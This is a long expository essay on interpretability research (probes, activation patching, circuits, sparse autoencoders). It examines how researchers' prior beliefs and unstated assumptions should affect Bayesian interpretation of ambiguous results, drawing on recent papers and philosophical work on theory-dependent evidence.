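# How prior beliefs should shape the interpretation of ambiguous interpretability evidence

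## Probes, circuits and the ambiguity of their results

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network, whereas most evaluation records only its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. The finished network is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers, so researchers measure its internal states, alter some of them, and infer from the results what the network computes.

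Results from probes and circuit analysis often fit more than one account of the network, and the researcher choosing among these accounts usually favoured one before the experiment began. That preference may rest on years of earlier findings and be a sensible guide, but it may also determine the conclusion before the data have any effect. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the methods measure and how far each measurement falls short of the claims based on it.

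### The instruments

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Both read from these lists and add their output back, so researchers can treat the final result as a sum of contributions.

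A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on some of them without changing the network, and tests it on the rest. The probe's score measures how well an outside observer can decode the property from the activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define one direction in activation space.

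Activation patching does change something. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, say a question about France and the same question about Italy. She then repeats the first run with one internal activation replaced by its counterpart from the second, and compares the outputs:

effect of a component = score in the normal run − score in the patched run

where the score might be how strongly the network prefers the right answer. A blunter version, ablation, sets the activation to zero or to its average. Either way she measures the causal effect of the component on the output.

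A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The best-known example continues a repeated sequence such as A B C A B with C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C carries a trace of the first B. At the second B, a later head uses that trace to locate C and predict it. To support such a claim, researchers check whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the circuit alone reproduces it. Small circuits rarely pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

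Sparse autoencoders address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "features" while using only a few at a time. Its training objective is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on feature activity. The resulting features are unlabelled directions, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label such as "harmful requests".

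### From a measurement to a claim

A probe score measures what information is available in a network's activations, but people want to make claims about what the network does with that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction between represented and used information from neuroscience. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those activity patterns predict how the person will categorise it. Neural networks can also represent information that they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models whose task did not, and probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

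One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to erase that information. The researcher subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction, then checks whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the erased information probably mattered, though erasure can also damage neighbouring information. If performance doesn't change, the result is less informative than it seems, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Barez and colleagues warn against treating such a null result as proof that the model doesn't use the information.

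Even a clean causal effect shows only that a component matters to a behaviour, not what it contributes. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. Briefly silencing a certain brain region stops a zebra finch from singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the same region causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Similarly, in language models, after a researcher ablates some attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines the component's own contribution with the response of everything after it.

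In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks hurt performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, which is the usual standard for calling a circuit real. But ablating a different task's circuit hurt almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher who expected to find an addition circuit, and saw addition accuracy collapse when she ablated it, would think she had confirmed her expectation, even though ablating another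 task's circuit would have caused much the same collapse.

Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent across examples of the same task. Ablating a task's neuron-level circuit hurt performance on that task far more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. But with the first method, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

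Labels fail differently, because the person who writes one has seen only some of the texts that might activate the feature or neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, appeared to encode a simple concept when the researchers looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly in one dataset, and a different concept when they ran the same model on another dataset.

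More recent work on sparse autoencoders shows that a feature's label can overstate what the feature represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text, which earlier researchers had used as the mark of a "reasoning feature". They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the features activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of genuine reasoning that did not. No feature met all of the team's criteria. Those criteria are strict, and a feature that fails them could still be of some use for studying reasoning, but calling it a "reasoning feature"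 claims much more than that it responds to words that accompany reasoning.

A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but overstate how reliably the feature responds to it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real activating examples, against 83% for real examples, so bad imitations do not explain the failures. Six percent is a small share, but the team had already excluded most of the features it sampled, including rare ones and ones that failed on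 shortened versions of their own examples, and it acknowledges that this may favour simpler features.

### What a result is worth

Probability theory has a standard way to express how far a result should move someone between rival accounts. The prior is the probability that a researcher gives a hypothesis before seeing a particular result, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, written in odds, connects the three:

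posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that an attention head copies names and 80% to the hypothesis that it does general-purpose work, so her prior odds are 1 to 4. She runs a patching experiment and gets a result that is three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Her posterior odds are then 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the result had been equally probable under both hypotheses, her probability would have stayed at 20%, even if the effect had been large.

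A result is ambiguous if two or more plausible hypotheses predict it about equally well, or if nobody has worked out how probable it is under each hypothesis. The second kind of ambiguity is common in interpretability because researchers report scores or effect sizes rather than likelihood ratios.

### A probe for truth

When a probe separates true statements from false ones well above chance, there are three competing explanations. The model may compute a truth variable and use it to produce its answers. It may carry information about truth that no later step uses. Or the probe may have picked up a property that correlates with truth in the dataset, such as typical wording or how often a claim appears in the training text. The labels in such experiments record whether a statement is true, not whether the model treats it as true, so saying that the model "believes" some statements and disbelieves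 others goes beyond the data.

All three predict a good score on the original dataset. They part company on further tests:

| Reading | Test on statements with different wording | Swap the activation along the probe's direction between a true and a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Truth variable, used | Score stays high | The model's answers shift accordingly |
| Truth information, unused | Score stays high | Answers stay as they were |
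| Correlated property | Score falls once the property and truth come apart | Answers change only if the model uses the correlated property |

Each reading has some support before any probing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, because speakers are fairly consistent in how truthful they are. A model that identifies early whether a passage is reliable can predict the rest better, so training can favor forming and using a truth variable. The paper also cautions that natural text confounds truth with style, topic and frequency, and that a probe trained on raw text may find only these.

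The rewording test has now produced both outcomes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had published in 2023, and asked how well a classifier would do if it saw only the letters and words of each statement and never the model. On two datasets of number comparisons it reached 0.97 to 0.99. Even a perfect probe score there would add almost nothing, since the wording alone gives the answer away. On most other datasets the wording-only classifier was near chance. When Garg trained it on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5, and the published probes scored 0.97. One and the same score can thus be nearly worthless on one dataset and informative on another. (A network with random weights can supply a different kind of baseline.)

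Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a probe tracks truth or a correlated property can also depend on the layer. They trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onward, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they got almost every negated statement wrong, calling true ones false and false ones true, so the direction they had found reversed its relation to truth under negation. In the middle layers of the 32-layer model, the same training procedure produced probes that handled both forms. The correlated-property reading therefore fits the early layers well but has much less support in the middle ones.

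None of this separates a truth variable that the model uses from truth information that it ignores. Suppose a researcher assigns 30% to "used", 30% to "unused" and 40% to "correlated property". A near-perfect score on the number comparisons is about equally probable under all three, so her beliefs barely change. Suppose the probe then transfers to translations, which has probability 0.8 under either truth reading and 0.1 under the correlated-property reading. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to sum to one gives 46%, 46% and 8%. Only the swap can distinguish "used" from "unused". If the model's answers shift, and that has probability 0.8 under "used" and 0.1 under each of the other readings, she ends at 87% for "used".

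The 0.1 likelihood for transfer is somewhat doubtful because it depends on which correlates the researcher has thought of. Garg's comparison rules out letters and words as the explanation, but correct translations are probably also more frequent in training text than wrong ones, and a probe that tracks frequency might transfer too. Some rival interpretations may also be impossible to distinguish with any data the researcher could collect.

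A colleague who starts at 80% for "used" and 10% for each alternative reaches 88% after the same translation result. The odds between "used" and "unused" were 8 to 1 before the result and are still 8 to 1 after it, so her confidence on that question comes entirely from her prior. Suppose the swap then leaves the answers unchanged, which has probability 0.2 if the variable is in use (because of duplicate routes) and 0.9 otherwise. The first researcher falls to 16% for "used", and the colleague falls to 61%.

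Both people have applied the rule correctly to the same data. This leaves open whether they may also let their prior beliefs guide how they interpret an unclear result. They also choose the datasets, write the labels and decide when to stop testing, so they need safeguards to keep those choices from favouring the answer they expect. If the 80% was a mistake, it matters how far the error spreads and what evidence would correct it.

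## Why every reading of a network rests on some assumption

Someone might tell the two researchers who ended at 16% and 61% to start again with no opinion and let the data decide. The main argument for allowing priors in interpretability is that nobody can do this:

1. The data about a network often fit several explanations that cannot all be true.
2. Choosing one of them requires an assumption that the data do not supply.
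3. An assumption with a good record is a better basis for the choice than an arbitrary or hidden one.

So a researcher who settles on one explanation may rely on a prior belief, and it should be one that she has stated and that has worked before.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Statisticians call a question identifiable if the data someone could collect would distinguish its possible answers. Formally, any two different answers θ and θ′ must assign different probabilities to at least some of the possible data. If they assign the same probabilities to all of it, no experiment can change the odds between them from their prior value.

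In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

One common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. One team tried this on a network that computes XOR. They listed every sub-network that linked the inputs to the output, ran each one alone, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values matched each neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. A fuller search would have found more, because the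 team did not count merely swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation and allowed each gate only one neuron.

The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The team tested just two algorithms for computing XOR and found 159 ways to place their variables in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

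Many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. But the explanations include different algorithms as well as different locations, and the XOR network was not unusual. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and when the team increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one.

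The ambiguity may shrink in networks that do more than compute XOR, which has only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling beyond four gates. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run such a count on a language model. The team accepts that its toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argues that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale has to show why.

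### Maps that match any algorithm

The second result is a proof. Researchers who use the algorithm-first strategy need an alignment map, a reversible translation between the network's activations and new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They translate the activations, swap the value of one variable, translate back, and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the formal definition of a match allows any reversible map.

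Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof needs four further conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Every output must be reachable from every layer. And the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one spare neuron in each layer.

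The proof constructs a map that itself computes the algorithm's answers. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a single coordinate can identify the entire input. The map makes every coordinate do this, so the researcher can recover a variable's value from whichever coordinate she assigns to it. She then replaces that coordinate with its value on a second input. The resulting mixture never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can translate it back to any unused pattern of activations. The mixture identifies both inputs, and so determines the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. The map can therefore send it to a pattern from which the network gives that answer. An unused pattern is always available because uncountably many patterns lead to each answer, while the mixtures are countable.

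Suppose a task presents four objects in two pairs, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. On an input where neither pair matches, the researcher swaps in "the first pair matches" from another input, so the algorithm now predicts no. The map sends this mixture to a pattern that makes the network output no. The prediction comes true, but this only required the network to be able to output no.

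Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, but a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from data. They therefore trained flexible maps, which were small reversible neural networks, on networks with random weights. On the four-object task, which has only two possible answers, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy. They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The candidate algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick one. Flexible maps aligned it almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested, none of which could do the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

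But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. Testing on new material therefore exposes some false matches, though it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain. In the XOR experiment, thousands of explanations had survived, and there was hardly any new material to test them on.

### The assumptions in use

Since the data fit several explanations, researchers rule some out by assuming something about how networks are built. They rely mostly on four such assumptions.

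Linear encoding is the assumption that a network stores a concept along a direction, or in a flat subspace, of its activations. It justifies linear probes and linear alignment maps, and excludes the contrived maps of the proof. Claims about where a network computes something can depend entirely on this assumption. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, they found, as previous researchers had, that the variables of the four-object task were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in earlier ones. The difference vanished when they used flexible maps. The conclusion that the network compares the pairs in its early layers therefore depends on both the data and the assumption of linear encoding. At least in its strictest form, the assumption also has known exceptions, since researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

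Sparse autoencoders build in two assumptions, linearity and sparsity (only a few features are active at a time). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that some versions add a third, that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder has therefore already decided what a feature can look like, though she may think the features are emerging from the data. Her choice of dictionary size also affects which features she finds. About a third of the features in one large autoencoder had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data.

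The search for circuits depends on the assumption of modularity, which is that a limited set of components carries out a behaviour more or less separately from the rest. The assumption has some support, since engineers can often remove much of a network without hurting its performance. But ablating another task's circuit often does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own, which counts against it. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as itself a hypothesis. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still decode task variables from the rest of the population after excluding every neuron selective for them.

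Finally, researchers often assume that the network learned the textbook algorithm, the procedure a programmer would use. Méloux and colleagues observe that the field has no systematic way of choosing candidate algorithms, so people propose a few by hand. Yet even XOR has 56 different formulas of modest depth. For addition, the natural candidate is adding column by column and carrying, but one study of language models found that they represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Assuming the textbook algorithm is riskier than assuming linear encoding because it selects a single explanation, while linear encoding only rules some out.

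### Explanatory Optimism

All four rest on a belief that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this belief openly as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They compare the concepts a machine uses with those a human can understand. People may come to understand more of the machine's concepts through effort and good teaching, and those they can never understand are "alien concepts". Under the strong principle, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak principle claims only that they can understand most of it.

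They do not argue that either version is true. They claim that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the weak version is false, and they call on others to define the terms and look for proofs or refutations. The principle is hard to test as it stands. A circuit that accounts for 70% of a behaviour fits the weak version, but the other 30% could be alien or merely unexplored.

Needing a belief to justify a research programme is not evidence that the belief is true. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain computation has a form people can understand. That may be enough to make the project worth starting. If a neat explanation and one that nobody can put into words then survive her experiments equally well, the neat one still has a probability of 30%, even though it is the only one she could publish. Because Ayonrinde and Jaburi have stated the principle, a colleague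 can object and ask what probability she is giving it. An unstated preference for neat explanations would affect her conclusion in the same way, but the colleague would have nothing to question.

### Declining to choose

Researchers should often report every explanation that survives testing instead of picking one. If all 85 XOR circuits shared a neuron, researchers could say that the neuron was necessary without choosing among the circuits. Explanations of larger models may overlap in a similar way. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces.

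Reporting the whole set of explanations still involves assumptions. The XOR count covers only explanations made of logic gates, so the team had already decided what kind of explanation could be counted. When the explanations disagree about something that matters, anyone acting on the result must also decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose that 120 of the 159 placements belonged to one algorithm and 39 to the other. The first algorithm has a probability of 75% if all placements are treated as equally likely, but 50% if the two algorithms are. Both choices seem neutral, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

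Pragmatists decline to choose for a different reason, because they doubt that there is one correct explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, regard explanations as simplified models that are good to the extent that they help people predict and control a system. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield identical predictions.

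This view settles some disputes, including one over a patching method. Critics showed that the method could change a model's output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and defenders replied that the resulting explanation still allowed them to predict and manipulate the model. That explanation may be good enough for steering a model, but it would be a poor basis for a monitor meant to warn of what the model is about to do, because the monitor could be tracking a dormant pathway.

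Pragmatists need assumptions too, because they care about predictions for cases that nobody has observed yet. Explanations that agree on all past data can disagree on those cases, as the flexible maps showed when the names changed. Anyone who relies on an explanation for new cases is assuming that its success will carry over. Dirupo and her co-authors acknowledge that selection among equally good explanations rests on "arbitrary inductive biases that are rarely validated". They propose attaching a measure of uncertainty to each explanation, which makes the problem visible but still requires someone to specify which explanations to consider.

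### When the record presupposes the assumption

According to the third premise, we should favor assumptions with a good record, but much of that record comes from methods that already make the assumption. Linear encoding, for example, has its reputation in good part because linear probes and linear maps have succeeded. Sutter and colleagues themselves ask what such methods can teach us about the hypotheses they rely on.

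A method that relies on an assumption can still provide evidence about it if the method can fail. Suppose a linear map aligns well in 90% of cases where the network encodes a variable linearly and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and two independent successes raise a researcher's credence in linear encoding from 50% to 90%. If people publish only their successes, however, every published result is a success whether or not the assumption holds, so another one provides almost no evidence. A success is equally uninformative if the map is so flexible that it nearly always succeeds, even if every failure is published.

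By this standard, the record of linear encoding gives some support for assuming it. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned to complete the sentences about names, the accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear encoding, but they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have been supplying part of the answer. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding of the features in question. A good record for grammatical number, for example, would not automatically transfer to deception.

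The need for some assumption therefore only partly justifies the one a researcher chooses. Nobody can fault her for making an assumption, since every alternative reading needs one too, but they can fault her for making a bad one, provided they know what it was.

### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of them in passing, and four stated none. Five offered a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions that the causal claim needed, and three more did so with caveats. The only two papers that kept the score and the assumptions apart were critiques of existing methods. The scores and the gaps they leave look like this:

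| Method | Score that authors usually report | Assumption that the score leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The effect does not run through dormant or parallel pathways |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real alignment and did not create one |
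| Probing with ablation | Drop in performance | The information sits in one place and the ablation removes all of it |

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and a single coder classified them, so the audit cannot show how common the omission is. A second sample of 30 papers had two coders, but they worked only from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They found no assumptions section in any of the 30, but this is weak evidence because an abstract would rarely mention one. They judged that either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. They agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. The evidence shows that some leading papers have left their assumptions unstated, but it is too weak to support a precise rate.

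Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule with five parts. Authors should state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text they should list their assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each. For every core assumption they should provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu answer the complaint that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science by saying that the rule applies only to those who make causal claims. They are more concerned that authors will paste in the same paragraph every time, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell substantive statements from boilerplate.

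It would help if authors also said how probable they think each assumption is, which the rule does not require. A patching study might assume that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that the patch activates no dormant pathway, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour. If each assumption has an 80% probability and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. A reader who accepts each one as fairly safe may not notice that there is almost an even chance that at least one is false.

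## What a prior belief may change in the reading of a result

Suppose a researcher has stated her assumptions and given each one a probability. When a result arrives, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying her prior odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio. Her prior odds therefore affect how probable the hypothesis ends up, but they don't affect the likelihood ratio, provided that the hypothesis and its alternative are both specific enough to fix how probable the result is.

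The researcher who starts with a probability of 0.2 that an attention head copies names reaches about 0.43 after a result with a likelihood ratio of 3. A colleague who starts at 0.8 and accepts the same ratio goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, or about 0.92. They still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. Percentage points are a poor measure of how strong a result is, because one researcher moved 23 points and the other 12, although both multiplied their odds by three.

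Now suppose the colleague thinks the result fits her view so well that she treats it as ten times as probable under her hypothesis. She ends at a probability of 0.98. She has counted her prior twice, once in her starting odds and once in the likelihood ratio, an error called double updating.

Few hypotheses in interpretability are specific enough for such a simple calculation. "The head does something else" covers many jobs, and the result may be more probable under some of them than others. Suppose the result has probability 0.6 if the head copies names, 0.1 if it only attends to the previous word, and 0.5 if it copies every noun. A researcher who thinks previous-word attention is three times as likely as noun copying gives the result an average probability of 0.2 under "something else", which makes the likelihood ratio 3. With the opposite weights, the average is 0.4 and the ratio is 1.5.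 Her prior belief about what the head does if it doesn't copy names can therefore legitimately change the likelihood ratio, but how strongly she believes that it does copy names still has no effect on it.

### When the method may be at fault

A prior can also change whether a researcher trusts the experiment. A script may pair activations with the wrong labels or patch the wrong token, and a surprising result is often the first sign of such an error. Under Bayes' rule, she can, within limits, count a result that contradicts her prior as evidence that the method is faulty.

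Suppose a result E counts against a hypothesis H. The method is faulty with probability 0.2, and then E has probability 0.5 whatever is true. If the method is sound, E has probability 0.05 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. Averaging over both possibilities gives:

P(E if H is true) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

P(E if H is false) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

E is therefore about 5.9 times as probable if H is false. With a method known to be sound, the ratio would be 18. The possible fault removes about two-thirds of the ratio for everybody, whatever they think of H. A believer with a prior of 0.9 in H and a sceptic with a prior of 0.1 then end up here:

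| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H after E | 61% | 2% |
| Probability that the method is faulty after E | 48% | 13% |
| Probability of H if a later check finds the method sound | 33% | 0.6% |
| Probability of H if a later check finds it faulty | 90% | 10% |

The believer's suspicion of the method is reasonable because, given her view of H, a sound method had only a 13.5% chance of producing E, while a faulty one had a 50% chance. But her confidence in H still drops from 90% to 61%, and if she goes through the code and finds nothing wrong, it drops to 33%. Even someone who began 99.9% sure of H would put the chance of a fault at only 71%, which is almost the most these numbers allow.

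Someone who doubts the method when a result contradicts her belief must also doubt it when a result supports her belief. Given the possible fault, a result supporting H favours it by a ratio of 4.8, rather than the 9.5 a sound method would give. Suppose the believer runs two experiments, each with its own 20% chance of a fault, and gets one result for H and one against. If she allows for a fault in both, the results nearly cancel, and her confidence in H falls from 90% to 88%. If she allows for a fault only in the result against H, her confidence rises to 94%. A sceptic who allows for a fault only in the result for H falls from 10% to 3%, when the evidence should have left him at 8%.

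If she doubts the method because of one unwelcome result, she must also discount the welcome results it gives on other questions. Suppose she applies the same method, with the possible fault still in it, to an unrelated hypothesis and gets a result she likes. Because she now thinks a fault 48% likely, she can count that result at a ratio of only 2.5, while the sceptic can count it at 5.8.

Both lower their probability for H after E because they agree about how the method behaves. If they disagreed about that, the same result could move their probabilities in opposite directions. In the early layers of one Llama model, probes trained on plain statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards. Suppose two people use a probe to judge a negated statement that each thinks is 50% likely to be true. A positive score has probability 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. These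 probabilities are swapped if the probe's direction has flipped, which one person thinks is 10% likely and the other 80% likely. A positive score raises the first person's probability that the statement is true to 82% and lowers the second's to 26%.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people who update correctly on shared evidence move apart because they are unsure about a side question of this kind. Even very slight uncertainty about likelihoods can leave them disagreeing substantially after unlimited data. The paper also proves that people can diverge on every question at once. Suppose they learn that two claims are either both true or both false. Someone who gave each claim a 62.5% probability can rise to 75% on both, while someone who gave each 37.5% can fall to 25%. A widening disagreement therefore doesn't show that anyone has reasoned badly.

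### Evidence that depends on a theory

The faulty-method calculation worked because the researcher had listed the fault beforehand and updated on the result E itself. People often update on an interpretation instead. For example, they record that the network represents truth when they have observed only a probe score of 0.97.

Gallow (2014), in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, uses a simple case to show what then goes wrong. Sabeen thinks a cube is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal, and gives a 10% chance to a trick light that can make an object look any colour. The cube looks red, so she becomes confident that it is red. Then she looks up and notices the trick light, so she should go back to 50%.

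The standard rule, conditionalization, tells someone who has become certain of a piece of evidence to adopt the probabilities she previously held on the supposition that the evidence was true. If Sabeen recorded "the cube is red", this rule can't return her to her earlier confidence. Before she looked, she considered the lighting irrelevant to the cube's colour. Conditionalizing on the colour leaves the lighting irrelevant, so learning about the light can't change her confidence in red. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule for uncertain evidence has the same defect.

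In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg turned this into a dilemma by arguing that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both holism and commutativity. Holism is the view that what an experience justifies depends on background beliefs, and that later discoveries about the background can undercut that justification. Commutativity is the principle that the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter.

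An obvious fix is to record a weaker claim as evidence. If Sabeen updates on "the cube looks red", she can respond correctly to the trick light. Gallow objects that this only moves the problem, since she might learn that someone had given her a drug that makes her misjudge how things look. Similarly, a researcher who records "the probe scored 0.97" instead of "the network represents truth" may discover that her script computed the score on the training data. Recording the weaker claim still helps, because it can be wrong in fewer ways.

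Gallow proposes a different rule. Sabeen's experience supplies evidence with conditions attached: if the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the colour. She updates separately under each background theory tᵢ, on the evidence eᵢ that she would have if that theory were true, and averages the answers:

new P(p) = Σᵢ P(p given tᵢ and eᵢ) × P(tᵢ)

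This gives 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 for red, and when she learns of the trick light, she returns to 0.5. Conditionalizing instead on the sentence "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" would cut her confidence in normal lighting from 90% to about 82%. Her confidence would drop by the same amount if she saw green, so a bookmaker could profit whichever color she saw. He sells her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, waits until she has looked, and buys it back for $90.

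In its simple form, the rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories. In the faulty-method example, it therefore keeps the probability of a fault at 20% and lowers the believer's probability for H from 90% to 45%, when it should be 61%. Gallow adds a step that raises or lowers each theory's probability according to how well it predicted the evidence that the theories agree on. Here they agree that the method produced E, and updating on that gives the believer 48% for a fault and 61% for H. The simple rule can also give different answers when the evidence arrives in a different order. Gallow's remedy is to keep the initial beliefs and the whole record of evidence, and to recompute from the start each time. A laboratory can do the same by keeping its raw activations and original priors as well as its latest conclusions.

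Some philosophers deny that there is a problem. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and that the rule lets later discoveries undercut earlier evidence if the set is suitable. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also defends the standard rules. For someone reading a probe result, the choice of rule probably matters less than the list of possible faults, because none of these rules lets her give weight to a fault she never considered.

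### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome results

In practice, researchers rarely estimate the probability of a fault. They look for one, and they look harder when they dislike the result. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) asks whether this can be reasonable, and first distinguishes it from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that because H is true, any evidence against H is misleading and he may ignore it. But once he has that evidence, he may no longer be justified in believing H. His conclusions would also depend on the order in which he got the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, he would side with whichever he consulted first.

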